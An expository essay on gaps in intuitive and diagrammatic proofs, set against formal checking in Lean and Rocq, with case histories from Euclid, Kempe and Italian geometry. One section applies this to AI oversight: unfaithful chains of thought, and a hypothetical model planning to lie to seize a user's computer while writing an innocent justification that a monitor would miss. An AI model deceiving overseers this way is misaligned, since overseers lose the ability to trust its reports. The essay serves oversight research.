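# Can reasoning that humans find intuitive hide gaps that formal checking would catch?

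## Proofs, formal checks and explanations: the basic terms

A mathematical proof is an argument that a statement must be true, given other statements that the reader already accepts. Mathematicians write proofs for one another, and a result usually counts as proved once competent readers have read the argument and found no errors. This has mostly worked well, but some proofs convinced careful readers for years, often with the help of a diagram, even though they relied on a step nobody had justified. Since the 1960s, researchers have developed programs that check proofs more strictly, by testing each step against fixed rules.

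The contrast now matters outside mathematics. Language models, the AI systems that produce text, explain their answers in words, and developers train many of them partly on people's ratings of what they write. This training could make their explanations easier to believe without making them more accurate. Experiments can test whether it does, but understanding those experiments requires some terms, most of which come from the study of proof.

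### Ordinary proofs and formal proofs

Here is an ordinary proof of the theorem that if a whole number n is even, then mn is even for every whole number m. Since n is even, n = 2k for some whole number k. Then mn = m(2k) = 2(mk), which is twice a whole number, so mn is even.

Almost everyone accepts this proof, but its step from m(2k) to 2(mk) depends on a rule for reordering factors that the proof never mentions. In *Formal Proof* (2008), the mathematician Thomas Hales describes such omissions as normal. Mathematicians skip routine steps and assume a great deal of context so that other mathematicians can follow them easily. They also rely on intuitive arguments that a trained person could make rigorous, especially in topology and geometry.

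In a formal proof every step follows by a fixed rule from stated axioms, the assumptions from which everything starts, so that a machine can check it. People write formal proofs in a proof assistant, which Hales (2014), in *Developments in Formal Proofs*, describes as interactive software for preparing proof scripts that a computer can verify from the rules of logic and the axioms. Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) and HOL Light are well-known examples. Here is the same theorem in Lean, adapted from an example in the textbook *Mathematics in Lean*:

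```
theorem even_times (m n : Nat) (h : ∃ k, n = 2 * k) : ∃ l, m * n = 2 * l := by
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := h
  exact ⟨m * k, by rw [hk, Nat.mul_left_comm]⟩
```

The first line states the theorem, where ∃ means "there exists" and h names the assumption that n is twice some number. The second line calls that number k and gives the equation n = 2k the name hk. The third line supplies m × k as the number l, which leaves the equation m × n = 2 × (m × k) to prove. The command rw proves it by replacing n with 2 × k and then applying Nat.mul_left_comm, a theorem from Lean's library that permits the reordering. Without Nat.mul_left_comm, Lean rejects the proof and lists m × (2 × k) = 2 × (m × k) as unproved, even though the theorem is still true and most readers would find the step obvious.

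Commands such as rw are "tactics", small programs that build the detailed proof for the user. According to Lean's reference manual, users don't need to trust tactics, because each one produces a proof term, a complete record of the logical steps, and passes it to the kernel, the small core of the proof assistant that accepts or rejects each step. If a faulty tactic produces a bad record, the kernel rejects it. Users do need to trust the kernel, so it is kept small. By Hales's count, HOL Light rests on ten rules of inference and three axioms, and several of the rules are as simple as "if a = b and b = c, then a = c". Most proof assistants can also export the full record for other programs to check independently, as Avigad, de Moura and colleagues note in *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*.

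A checker, human or machine, is sound if it accepts nothing false. A checker and a prover are together complete if the prover can show that correct answers are correct and the checker then accepts them. Proof assistants prioritise soundness, which makes them laborious to use. According to Quanta Magazine's *In Math, Rigor Is Vital* (2026), people usually need months to write and vet definitions and proofs in the proof assistant Lean, although some proofs take only weeks and AI has begun to speed up the work. The formal statement that a proof establishes, or that a verified program satisfies, is called its specification. Lean's manual warns that Lean cannot check whether the specification is the statement its author meant.

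Pictures recur in the history of mistaken proofs. Hales gives the example of proving that a graph, a network of points and connecting lines, can be laid out flat with no lines crossing. An ordinary proof may simply draw it that way, while the formal version replaces the drawing with a careful argument. Diagrams are not inherently unreliable. Mathematicians mostly treat them as an aid to finding a proof, but logicians have also built systems of diagrams with explicit rules and proved them sound and complete, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Diagrams and Diagrammatical Reasoning* (2001) recounts. A formal check can use any notation, as long as someone has written down the rules.

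### Gaps, false theorems and untrue accounts

A gap is a step in an argument that does not follow from what the author has stated, whether or not the conclusion is true. Logic textbooks illustrate the idea with arguments like "Elvis is a man, so Elvis is mortal", which needs the further premise that all men are mortal. (Grennan (1994), in *Are "Gap-Fillers" Missing Premisses?*, disputes the textbooks' analysis of what the extra premise does, though not that the argument's quality depends on it.)

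Gaps are hard to define for real mathematics. The philosopher Yacin Hamami tries several definitions in *Mathematical Rigor, Proof Gap and the Validity of Mathematical Inference*. If a gap is any step for which the author has not written out a formal derivation, then nearly every published proof is full of gaps, which is not how mathematicians see them. If a step is free of gaps whenever a formal derivation exists, then an author may go in one line from the axioms to the prime number theorem, a deep result about how the primes thin out, because people have derived that theorem formally. That step is logically valid, but no reader could follow it, which is better treated as a separate defect. The proof about even numbers skips much less when it reorders factors without saying so, and the step follows from arithmetic that writer and reader share. Lean still rejects it, so a rejection does not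 by itself show that an argument has a gap.

Hamami also reports that the philosopher Don Fallis classifies gaps by what the author was doing. The author may have had a mistaken argument in mind, left part of a good argument unwritten, or never checked directly that the step follows. These can look exactly alike on the page. Andersen (2020), in *Acceptable gaps in mathematical proofs*, interviewed mathematicians about how they referee papers and found that authors often leave gaps on purpose, and that referees limit how many gaps of certain kinds are published.

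A true theorem, then, can have a gap in its proof. For example, someone might argue that n(n + 1) is even for every whole number n because 1 × 2, 2 × 3, 3 × 4 and 4 × 5 are all even and the pattern continues. The claim is true, but four cases do not prove it. The missing premise is that one of any two neighbouring whole numbers is even. With that premise, the theorem about even products completes the proof. Euclid's first proposition is also true, but his proof assumes without justification that two circles in the construction cross.

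A false statement can have a convincing proof. Suppose that a × c = b × c. Dividing both sides by c gives a = b. Many people would accept this, but 3 × 0 = 5 × 0, and 3 is not 5. The proof is again missing a premise, that c is not zero, but this time adding it changes the statement being proved. A reader who overlooks the missing premise can't tell whether the omission is harmless, as with n(n + 1), or fatal, as it is here, but Lean would reject both proofs.

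Finally, a correct answer can come with a false account of how someone reached it. Suppose a pupil asked to work out 17 × 24 copies 408 from a neighbour, then writes underneath that 17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68 and 340 + 68 = 408. Every line is right and the argument has no gap, but it doesn't describe how the pupil got the answer. Many language models write a chain of thought, a text that serves as their reasoning, before they answer, and this text can also misdescribe how the model reached its answer. A model might take its answer from a hint in the question and then write a plausible derivation that leaves out the hint.

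### Legibility, persuasiveness and faithfulness

These failures require three different measures of an explanation. Legibility is how well a reader can follow an argument and spot any error in it. Persuasiveness is how likely a reader is to accept an argument, whether it is right or wrong. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what produced the answer.

Researchers on AI explanations do not all use these terms. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness from "plausibility", by which they mean how convincing an explanation is to people. Later work has broadened the meaning of plausibility. For Sun (2026), in the doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, it depends on whether an explanation appears coherent and understandable. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness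 in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) likewise ties it to the appearance of coherence, whether or not the reasoning is valid. Such definitions treat being easy to read and being easy to believe as nearly the same thing, but a study of whether readable explanations mislead people has to separate them.

The meaning of "legibility" has also drifted, as Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) point out in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*. For Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, legible reasoning is clear and easy to check. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, ask only whether a human can read and follow the text, and they state that confused or mistaken reasoning can still get the top score. They score "coverage" separately, meaning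 whether the text contains all the reasoning a person would need. When they removed paragraphs or an important step from good chains of thought and had a language model rate the edited versions, the coverage scores fell but the legibility scores often stayed high. Text can read smoothly with part of its reasoning missing, which is a good reason to include spotting errors in the definition of legibility.

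Any of the three properties can be present without the other two. Suppose the pupil copies a wrong answer, 398, and makes up working to match: 17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 58, total 398. The working is legible because a teacher can follow it and see that 58 should be 68. That visible error also makes it unpersuasive, and the working is not how the pupil got the answer.

An explanation can be persuasive without being understandable or faithful. Suppose a famous professor supports the answer 408 with a page of notation that no one else can decipher. Readers accept it because of the professor's name, but the professor actually used a pocket calculator. Hales describes a related real case. A proof by the mathematician Frederick Almgren ran to 1,728 pages in preprint, and Hales thought he would be lucky to work through it in a year, so he asked whether the reputations of the author and editors were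 enough for him to cite it. An explanation can also be faithful without being understandable or persuasive. A complete record of the calculator's electrical states would show exactly what produced the answer, but hardly anyone could follow it or would find it convincing.

The properties can separate, but that doesn't mean they usually do. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) reports that models trained only for faithfulness also received the highest legibility scores for their reasoning. However, the rater was again a language model, and the scores measured how easy the reasoning was to read, not how easy it was to find mistakes in it.

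The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that a checker accepts as right. It is zero for a sound checker, and for human readers it measures how persuasive wrong arguments are. The legibility tax is the accuracy a model loses when developers train it to produce solutions that are easy to check.

### What a formal check cannot reach

The comparison between AI explanations and mathematical proofs has one main limit. A formal check can catch a gap, which is a missing premise in an argument, but not unfaithfulness, which is a false report about a process. Suppose the pupil who copied 408 writes out the correct working in Lean. The kernel receives the statement 17 × 24 = 408 and a proof term, and it correctly accepts them. Nothing in them shows whether the pupil worked the answer out that way or copied it from a neighbour. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) similarly warns that a correct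 argument for an AI's answer may not be a true account of how the model decided.

This is mostly not a problem for mathematicians, because a theorem is no less true if its discoverer misremembers how they thought of it. They can even do without much understanding. In 2020 Peter Scholze, a Fields Medalist, asked for a formal check of one of his own proofs, which he still had small doubts about. Lean's developers (2026) recall that the team led by Johan Commelin verified and simplified the proof without fully understanding it.

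People who oversee an AI system, by contrast, often read its explanations to find out why it acted. Emmons and colleagues give the example of a model that plans to lie to a user to gain full control of the user's computer. A monitor can catch this if the chain of thought mentions the plan. If the model instead writes down an innocent and logically flawless reason, a proof checker would find no error. No tool checks explanations for faithfulness the way a kernel checks proofs. Emmons and colleagues say that researchers cannot measure faithfulness directly because they cannot yet fully interpret a model's internal computation as a process of reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg thought that a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when the explanation has legal consequences.

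Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, suspect that training on human ratings makes models' explanations more convincing and possibly less faithful. This possibility is worrying because people and models now judge reasoning that they could not have produced themselves. In May 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its models had disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry. *Asking the Right Question* (2026), an essay on using formal methods to oversee AI, discusses the result in an addendum, and its writer admits to not understanding the construction well enough to comment on the mathematics.

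Developers also hope that weaker models can monitor stronger ones by reading their chains of thought. Roytburg and colleagues note that this works only if the weaker model can find the gaps and errors. They collected 84,396 chains of thought from 12 models and measured how often two much smaller models could reach the right answer when given only the first part of a chain. Chains from more accurate models tended to help slightly less (a rank correlation of −0.39). The tendency was loose, since the most accurate model ranked second to last for helpfulness but the third most accurate ranked first.

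## Case histories: pictures that convinced readers of wrong proofs

### Every triangle is isosceles

An isosceles triangle has two equal sides, and most triangles are not isosceles. A short argument that has circulated since the 1890s seems to prove that every triangle is. The mathematician Sarah Hart (2024) presents it as a puzzle in *How to prove 1 = 0, and other mathematical illusions*. Readers know from the start that the conclusion is false and a step must be wrong, but many still struggle to find it.

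In any triangle ABC, the bisector of angle A meets the perpendicular bisector of BC at a point O. D is the midpoint of BC. The perpendiculars from O to the lines AB and AC meet them at P and Q, and segments join O to B and C. The usual sketch has O inside the triangle, with P and Q on the sides.

The argument compares three pairs of triangles and finds each pair congruent, meaning identical in shape and size.

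1. ODB and ODC share the side OD, have right angles at D, and have BD = DC. So OB = OC.
2. APO and AQO share the side AO, have equal angles at A, and have right angles at P and Q. So AP = AQ and OP = OQ.
3. OPB and OQC have right angles at P and Q, and the first two steps gave OB = OC and OP = OQ. So PB = QC.

Adding the pieces gives AB = AP + PB = AQ + QC = AC, and the triangle is isosceles.

In a triangle with A at (0, 0), B at (4, 0) and C at (0, 2), AB is 4 and AC is 2. The line y = x bisects the right angle at A. The midpoint D of BC is (2, 1), and the line through D perpendicular to BC is y = 2x − 3. These lines meet at O = (3, 3), outside the triangle on the far side of BC. The perpendiculars from O to the lines AB and AC meet them at P = (3, 0) and Q = (0, 3).

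All three congruences still hold, with OB = OC = √10, OP = OQ = 3, AP = AQ = 3, and PB = QC = 1. P lies between A and B, so AB = 3 + 1 = 4. But Q lies beyond C, so AC = 3 − 1 = 2. The only false step is the last one, AC = AQ + QC, which readers accept because the sketch shows Q between A and C.

The same thing happens in every triangle where AB and AC differ. Bogomolny points out in *All Triangles Are Isosceles* that the two lines always meet on the circle through A, B and C, so O is never inside the triangle. But redrawing the sketch with O outside the triangle isn't enough to remove the error. If both P and Q are drawn beyond the ends of their sides, the false result returns, since AB = AP − PB = AQ − QC = AC. Exactly one of the two points actually lies beyond the end of its side, a fact that appears nowhere in the written argument.

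Dove (2002), in *Can Pictures Prove?*, a philosophical defence of diagrams, blames the sketch for showing a special triangle and claims that the smaller triangles cannot be constructed when O is outside. The coordinates show that they can be, and the sketched triangle is not a special case, because no triangle with unequal sides AB and AC looks like that. Dove also reports a better diagnosis from E. A. Maxwell's 1959 book on mathematical fallacies. Maxwell observed that geometry has no definition of "inside" a figure, so readers decide whether a point is inside by looking. The proof here relies on that judgement without stating it, and a rough sketch leads readers to a mistake that an accurate drawing exposes at once.

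According to the Heidelberg Laureate Forum Foundation's *Fun with False Proofs*, the computer scientist Leslie Lamport concluded on seeing this example that you could not believe any proof you had written in a school geometry class. But the theorems pupils prove in those classes are true, so reading positions off a sketch must usually work, which is presumably why people keep doing it.

### Kempe's proof of the four colour theorem

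In 1852 Francis Guthrie was colouring the counties on a map of England and noticed that he needed only four colours to give neighbouring counties different colours. He asked whether four are enough for every map, not counting countries that touch only at a point as neighbours. In 1879 Alfred Kempe, a London barrister who had studied under the mathematician Arthur Cayley, published a proof that they are, and mathematicians accepted it for eleven years. According to MacTutor's *The four colour theorem*, the proof brought Kempe great acclaim. He later published two improved versions, and the second inspired the physicist P. G. Tait to write two papers on the theorem, which contained clever ideas and several basic errors.

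Kempe showed that every map has a country, X, with at most five neighbours. If four colours are enough for the rest of the map and the neighbours of X use only three of them, the fourth is free for X. The hard cases are those in which the neighbours use all four.

Kempe invented what mathematicians now call a Kempe chain. A red-green chain, for example, consists of a red country and every country you can reach from it by stepping only through red and green countries. Swapping red and green throughout the chain keeps the coloring valid, because every other country that borders the chain is blue or yellow.

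The proof is correct when X has four neighbours, A, B, C and D in order around it, coloured red, blue, green and yellow. If A and C are in different red-green chains, swapping the colours in A's chain turns A green and leaves C green, so X can be red. If A and C are in the same chain, that chain and X form a ring with B on one side and D on the other. A blue-yellow chain can't cross the ring, so B and D are in different blue-yellow chains. Swapping the colours in B's chain turns B yellow, so X can be blue.

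With five neighbours, one colour appears twice. Let A be red, B blue, C yellow, D green and E blue. A single swap sometimes frees a colour, as before. If it doesn't, a red-yellow chain joins A to C and a red-green chain joins A to D. The ring through A and C cuts B off from D and E, and the ring through A and D cuts E off from B and C. Kempe therefore made two swaps at once, exchanging blue and green in B's chain and blue and yellow in E's chain.

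| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the swaps | red | blue | yellow | green | blue |
| After both swaps | red | green | yellow | green | yellow |

None of the five neighbours is now blue, so X can be blue.

Each swap is safe by itself, but Kempe gave no reason why the two should be safe together. B's chain may contain a green country that borders a yellow country in E's chain. The first swap turns the green country blue, the second turns the yellow one blue, and two neighbours end up the same colour. Making the swaps one after the other does not help. The ring through A and D keeps E's chain away from C, and the first swap can break that ring by turning some of its green countries blue.

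In 1890 Percy Heawood, a lecturer at Durham, published a map on which Kempe's argument for the four-colour theorem fails. He also used the sound part of Kempe's reasoning to prove that five colours are always enough. Sipka, in *Kempe's "Proof" of the Four-Color Theorem*, recounts that neither Kempe nor any of his contemporaries could repair the original proof.

Sipka's description of the paper suggests that readers were misled by a picture they imagined rather than one Kempe printed. Kempe printed sixteen fairly simple diagrams and used most of them to illustrate definitions. He never drew a realistic map and carried out the swaps on it. Almost everything else was prose, so readers had to picture the two rings for themselves. It is natural to picture them meeting only at A, in which case the swaps do work. A drawing with enough detail exposed the error.

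*Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem* (Wilson, 2016) describes how Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem in 1976 by extending Kempe's strategy. Kempe had relied on the fact that every map contains a country with two, three, four or five neighbours, and his argument failed only for five. Appel and Haken replaced that case with a long list of larger groups of countries, 1,482 in the published version. They had to show that every map contains something on the list, and that any colouring of the rest of the map can be extended to each group, if necessary after swapping some colours. They did the first part by hand, examining about 10,000 arrangements, and used some 1,200 hours of computer time for the second.

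Mathematicians received this proof much less warmly than Kempe's, although it was correct and Kempe's had a fatal gap. When Haken presented it in Toronto that summer, the audience applauded politely, and one mathematician after another expressed unease about the computer. Some seemed to hope that the printouts contained an error. Their unease was reasonable, since nobody could read through the whole proof and they had no good way to check it. Still, the contrast with the reception of Kempe's readable proof shows how far readers' confidence can depend on whether they can follow an argument.

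The part done by hand later caused more concern. In 1994 Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas tried to check the proof, gave up after a week and spent a year writing their own, with 633 groups instead of 1,482. They used a computer for both parts because they thought it more reliable than people for arguments of this length.

A computer calculation is still not a formal proof, because the program may contain mistakes or compute something other than what the theorem requires. *The Four Colour Theorem* (Gonthier, 2008) reports a formal proof of the whole theorem, written in the proof assistant Rocq. One obstacle was the idea of a flat map, which mathematicians can describe topologically, through regions and curves in the plane, or combinatorially, by listing which pieces join which. Gonthier notes that people often confuse the two in arguments that are "both pictorially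 appealing and logically incomplete". The formal proof had to keep the two strictly separate, so Gonthier's team developed a purely combinatorial theory of flatness.

Kempe had already given a faulty proof of another true theorem. In 1876 he argued that for any algebraic curve, there is a linkage, an assembly of hinged rods, that draws it. The computer scientist Andrew Appel notes in *Graph Coloring and Machine Proofs in Computer Science, 1977-2017* that this proof was also wrong, and that Michael Kapovich and John Millson finally proved the result in 2002.

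### The Italian school

Kempe's gap was in one man's work, but in Italian algebraic geometry a whole community came to accept arguments that outsiders would have questioned.

In the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, Italians such as Guido Castelnuovo, Federigo Enriques and Francesco Severi were among the leaders in algebraic geometry, the study of curves and surfaces defined by polynomial equations. Quanta Magazine describes their strongly geometric style as lacking rigour and involving many errors. As standards gradually slipped, authors stated some theorems vaguely and left many proofs incomplete. Colleagues with the same training could fill in the missing steps from the same intuition, but they would then repeat any mistake in it.

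Severi made one such mistake in 1946. A node is a point where a surface pinches together, like the point where two cones touch tip to tip. Severi claimed that a surface of degree n, meaning one whose equation has highest total power n, has at most n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6 − 4 nodes. This formula gives the true maximum for degrees four and five, 16 and 31 respectively. For degree six it gives 52.

A simple count leads to the same formula. In homogeneous coordinates, the surface's equation has four partial derivatives, all polynomials of degree n − 1 that are zero at every node. A polynomial of this degree has n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6 coefficients. If requiring it to be zero at each node removes one free choice of coefficient, then the number of nodes can't exceed the number of coefficients minus four, because at least four free choices must remain to allow for the four derivatives.

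The gap is in the "if", because the nodes may be arranged so that a polynomial that is zero at some of them is automatically zero at others, which then add no new condition. Beniamino Segre, another Italian geometer, pointed out that Severi's claim was false. Mathematicians now know that a surface of degree six can have 65 nodes, more than the 56 coefficients in the count.

Another of Severi's claims lasted longer. In 1934 he treated two finite collections of points on a surface as equivalent if one can be carried into the other through certain simple families, and he claimed that finitely many parameters could describe all the resulting classes. In 1968 David Mumford proved that for many surfaces no finite number is enough. His proof relied on new mathematics rather than a closer reading of Severi's argument.

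Some results of the Italian school of algebraic geometry survived, including Enriques's classification of surfaces, which later geometers proved again by stricter methods. The school faded as the influence of Bourbaki spread. Bourbaki, a secret society of mathematicians founded in France in the 1930s, wrote textbooks that presented proofs as chains of deductions with little mention of the intuition behind them. Algebraic geometry became more reliable, but the mathematician Aravind Asok told Quanta Magazine that he regrets the loss of other ways of working.

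Of these cases, Italian geometry best shows how errors can build up when authors and readers think alike, but it is weaker evidence against pictures. The assumption behind the node formula concerns whether certain equations are independent, which nobody could have seen in a drawing. Vague definitions and tolerant colleagues probably did at least as much harm as geometric intuition.

### What the record leaves out

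Stories like these can't show that picture-like reasoning is especially prone to gaps, because people chose them for being failures. Hardly anyone writes the history of a geometric argument that readers found obvious and that was correct.

Suppose mathematicians in some field publish 1,000 proofs that rely on pictures and 100 that don't, and 2% of each kind are wrong. A historian who lists the failures will find twenty that involve pictures and two that don't. Pictures will look ten times as dangerous, even though they don't raise the error rate in this example. Geometry and topology are roughly like this, since almost everyone who works in them draws or imagines figures. To show that pictures make errors more likely, one would need the failure rate for each kind of proof, which the case histories don't provide because they include only failures.

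Lamport has estimated that roughly a third of refereed mathematical papers contain an incorrect theorem. This is an experienced reader's impression, not a count, and it covers papers of every kind. If it is even close, the famous cases are a tiny and unrepresentative fraction of the errors in print. Asok agrees that the literature contains many errors but still finds mathematics "remarkably robust".

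Purely symbolic arguments go wrong in much the same way. Hart gives an example with the infinite sum S = 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …, which is about 0.693. Rearrange it so that two negative terms follow each positive one:

(1 − 1/2 − 1/4) + (1/3 − 1/6 − 1/8) + …

Working out the first subtraction in each bracket gives

(1/2 − 1/4) + (1/6 − 1/8) + …

which is exactly half of the original sum. So S = S/2, and 0.693 equals 0.347. The unstated premise is that the order of the terms doesn't matter. That is true of every finite sum, and false of some infinite ones. The French mathematician Augustin-Louis Cauchy studied this series and concluded that mathematicians cannot rearrange infinite sums at will. Familiar notation did here what the sketch did for the triangle, making a step look routine in a case where it fails.

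Experts in symbolic reasoning have made lasting mistakes too. In 1933 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that a mechanical method can settle every formula in a certain class. In the last sentence of the paper, he added that the same proof worked for a larger class, in which formulas may also contain an equals sign. In the mid-1960s Stål Aanderaa showed that the proof does not carry over, and in the early 1980s Warren Goldfarb showed that the claim was false. The error had lasted about half a century, longer than Kempe's proof, and involved no picture. Calculations can also go wrong. In 1966 two mathematicians published the value 3 for a number associated with the finite group M22. They corrected it to 6 two years later, but the accepted value is now 12.

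Human readers found nearly all of these errors. Heawood used a map, Segre and Mumford used better geometry, and Aanderaa and Goldfarb used better logic. The formal proof of the four colour theorem confirmed the theorem more than a century after Heawood found Kempe's mistake. Careful readers can evidently catch subtle gaps, given enough time and a reason to look.

It is less clear how many errors readers miss. A proof assistant would have stopped Kempe at the double swap, because he would have had to prove that no two neighbouring countries end up with the same colour, and on Heawood's map two of them do. But we can't tell from a list of noticed errors whether it would have stopped the ones that no reader has noticed yet. Such a list also favours errors in proofs of false theorems, because a counterexample may turn up even if nobody rereads the proof, as the surfaces with too many nodes did.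 When a theorem is true but its proof has a gap, there is no counterexample to find, so somebody has to go back and check the steps.

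## Formal audits: what checkers found in Euclid and in modern proofs

Formalising a proof means rewriting it until a proof assistant accepts it. This forces someone to recheck every step, including steps in proofs of true theorems that nobody had reason to doubt. Mathematicians treated Euclid's *Elements*, a Greek textbook from about 300 BC, as the model of rigorous argument for some two thousand years. Nearly every proof in it comes with a diagram.

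### Two gaps in Euclid's first proof

In Proposition I.1, Euclid constructs an equilateral triangle on a given segment AB. He draws the circle with centre A that passes through B, and the circle with centre B that passes through A. Let C be a point where they cross. C is on the first circle, so AC = AB, and it is on the second, so BC = AB. All three sides are therefore equal.

Euclid's axioms don't guarantee that the circles cross. Suppose the plane contained only points whose two coordinates are both fractions of whole numbers. Euclid's postulates about drawing lines and circles would still hold. Put A at (0, 0) and B at (1, 0), so the circles are x² + y² = 1 and (x − 1)² + y² = 1. In the ordinary plane, they meet only where x = 1/2 and y = ±√3/2. Since √3 is not a fraction of whole numbers, the restricted plane has no point C where the circles meet.

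In *Proof-checking Euclid*, Beeson, Narboux and Wiedijk (2018) close the gap by adding an axiom that two circles share a point if one has a point inside the other and a point outside it. Extending BA beyond A by its own length gives a point D. Both B and D are on the circle centred at A. B is inside the other circle because it is that circle's centre, and D is outside it because BD is twice AB. So the circles share a point, which can serve as C.

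The same short proof has another gap. Euclid never shows that A, B and C are not all on one line, which they must not be if they are to form a triangle. If they were, one of them would lie between the other two, and part of a segment would be equal to the whole segment. Euclid's principle that the whole is greater than the part rules this out, but he doesn't mention it here. Beeson and colleagues prove the version they need as a lemma: if B is between A and C, then AB and AC are not equal. They apply it three times, once for each point that might be in the middle, and this takes up about half of their formal proof.

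### The audit of Book I

In "Proof-checking Euclid" (2019), Michael Beeson, Julien Narboux and Freek Wiedijk used computers to check proofs of all 48 propositions in Book I. They kept their axioms as close to Euclid's as they could and added the ones he had left out, such as rules about when one point lies between two others. They wrote the proofs in a simple language of their own, then translated them for the proof checkers HOL Light and Rocq, which both accepted them.

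Formally proving the 48 propositions in Book I of Euclid's Elements took 235 theorems in all. About seventy of these, labelled "Book Zero", are basic facts that Euclid's proofs need from the start, such as how four points can be ordered on a line. Roughly a hundred more fill later gaps or state variants of Euclid's results. For example, Euclid's proof of Pythagoras's theorem relies on every square being a parallelogram, which he neither states nor proves.

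Most of the gaps concern something that a reader can see in the diagram. Beeson and colleagues list five kinds, in which Euclid fails to prove that:

- a point in the diagram exists, for instance because two lines really do meet
- three points are not all on one line
- a point lies between two others
- two points are different
- two points are on the same side of a line, or on opposite sides

The checkers found dozens of gaps that they could fill, some easily and some with a good deal of work, and more serious problems in two proofs.

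The first is the proof of I.9, which bisects an angle. Take points A and C on the two sides of the angle, at equal distances from its vertex B. Use I.1 to build an equilateral triangle ACP on AC, and join B to P. Triangles BAP and BCP have equal sides, so angles ABP and CBP are equal.

If the angle at B is 60 degrees, ABC is equilateral and P may be the same point as B, so there is no line BP. Using the equilateral triangle on the other side of AC would avoid this, but I.1 produces only one triangle, with no control over which side it is on.

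The auditors also point out that Euclid has no axiom confining his figures to a plane. They think this was deliberate, because later books of the *Elements* deal with solids. Without such an axiom, the circles of I.1 are in effect spheres, and P could be anywhere on a ring around AC. The angles ABP and CBP are equal for nearly every point on the ring, but for most of them BP lies outside the plane of the angle, so it does not divide the angle. Beeson and colleagues call Euclid's proof of I.9 "fatally flawed". Their replacement first finds the midpoint M of AC, using a proof that dates only from 1965, and then joins B to M. Euclid worked in the opposite order, using I.9 to find midpoints in I.10.

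The second is the proof of I.7. The proposition is that if C and D are on the same side of AB, with AC = AD and BC = BD, then C and D are the same point. It is false without the condition about sides. With A at (0, 0), B at (2, 0), C at (1, 1) and D at (1, −1), all four lengths are √2, but C and D are different points on opposite sides of AB. Euclid includes the condition in the proposition but never uses it in the proof, and he couldn't have, because he never defined "same side".

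Euclid relies on the diagram. He supposes that C and D are different points and joins them. Since AC = AD, the angles ACD and ADC are equal, and since BC = BD, so are BCD and BDC. In the diagram, BCD is part of ACD, and ADC is part of BDC. So BDC > ADC = ACD > BCD = BDC, which makes BDC greater than itself, and that is absurd.

Euclid's argument gives no reason why either angle is part of the other. Beeson and colleagues could supply one only by dropping a perpendicular to a line from a point off it, which Euclid does not do until I.12. Even the last step, that no angle is greater than itself, is difficult to prove from their axioms. They ended up proving the early propositions in the order 1, 3, 15, 5, 4, 10, 12, 7, 6, 8, 9, 11.

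All 48 propositions are nevertheless true. With a proper definition of "same side", they hold in space of any number of dimensions as well as in the plane. This is some evidence that readers' intuition was reliable when they followed these proofs. But Book I is a favourable case, because generations of pupils drew its figures and would probably have soon noticed a false proposition about simple triangles.

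### The case for Euclid's diagrams

Some philosophers deny that Euclid's use of diagrams was careless. Their argument starts from Ken Manders's distinction between exact and co-exact properties, which *A formal system for Euclid's Elements* (Avigad, Dean and Mumma, 2009) adopts. Exact properties, such as the equality of two lengths or two angles, can fail if a line moves slightly. Co-exact properties, such as two lines crossing, a point lying between two others, or one angle being part of another, survive small changes to the drawing.

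Manders noticed that Euclid reads only co-exact properties off his diagrams. If a proof needs two lengths to be equal, Euclid justifies this in the text, even if they look equal in the diagram. On this reading, he was following a sensible rule, because a rough sketch can reliably show that two lines cross but not that two lengths are equal. All five kinds of gap in the audit involve co-exact properties, as one would expect if Manders is right.

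Avigad and colleagues also note that people in different cultures read, wrote and taught proofs like Euclid's for two thousand years with little disagreement about which steps were allowed. They argue that readers should have disagreed more if the proofs were really full of holes.

The rule is not enough, however, because the false proof that every triangle is isosceles also takes a co-exact property from a sketch, namely that a point lies between two others. In a simpler example from Avigad and colleagues, a line passes through points a and b, points c and d lie on opposite sides of it, and the line through c and d crosses it at e. Point e must lie between c and d. In most people's drawings it will also lie between a and b, but it doesn't have to. Someone using the diagram properly needs to know how it was constructed and which of its features every such construction would share.

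Their formal system, called E, makes this precise. It replaces the drawing with a list of the co-exact facts that the construction guarantees, and has explicit rules for deriving more. One rule says that two circles cross if a point a is on the first and inside the second, and a point b is on the second and inside the first. This rule applies immediately to the circles in I.1, because B is on the first circle and is the centre of the second, and A is on the second and is the centre of the first.

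Avigad and colleagues proved that E is sound and complete for ruler-and-compass constructions, meaning that everything it proves about them is true and that it can prove every truth about them that has the form of its theorems. The isosceles argument cannot succeed in E because the argument's conclusion is false.

Murphy, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Autoformalizing Euclidean Geometry*, tested this reading on all of Book I. They built a version of E in Lean as part of LeanEuclid, a benchmark for AI systems that translate ordinary proofs into formal ones. A person writes out the steps Euclid stated, and an automatic solver supplies the steps he left to the diagram. The solver may derive new facts about existing points and lines, but it may not draw anything new.

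Murphy and colleagues verified all 48 proofs while staying close to Euclid's text, which they say vindicates his use of diagrams. Their proof of I.1 took eight short commands. Their version claims only that the three lengths are equal, so it doesn't raise the question of whether the points form a triangle. They found several small gaps in Euclid's proofs. He sometimes used a stronger version of a theorem than the one he had proved, or treated one case and skipped others. Most of the skipped cases were harmless, for instance because they mirrored the one he gave.

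They object to only one omission, in I.24. The proposition is that if triangles ABC and DEF have AB = DE and AC = DF, and the angle at A is greater than the angle at D, then BC is greater than EF. Euclid constructs a point G with DG = DF and the angle EDG equal to the angle at A, so that EG = BC. It is then enough to show that in triangle EFG the angle at F is greater than the angle at G, because the longer side is opposite the greater angle.

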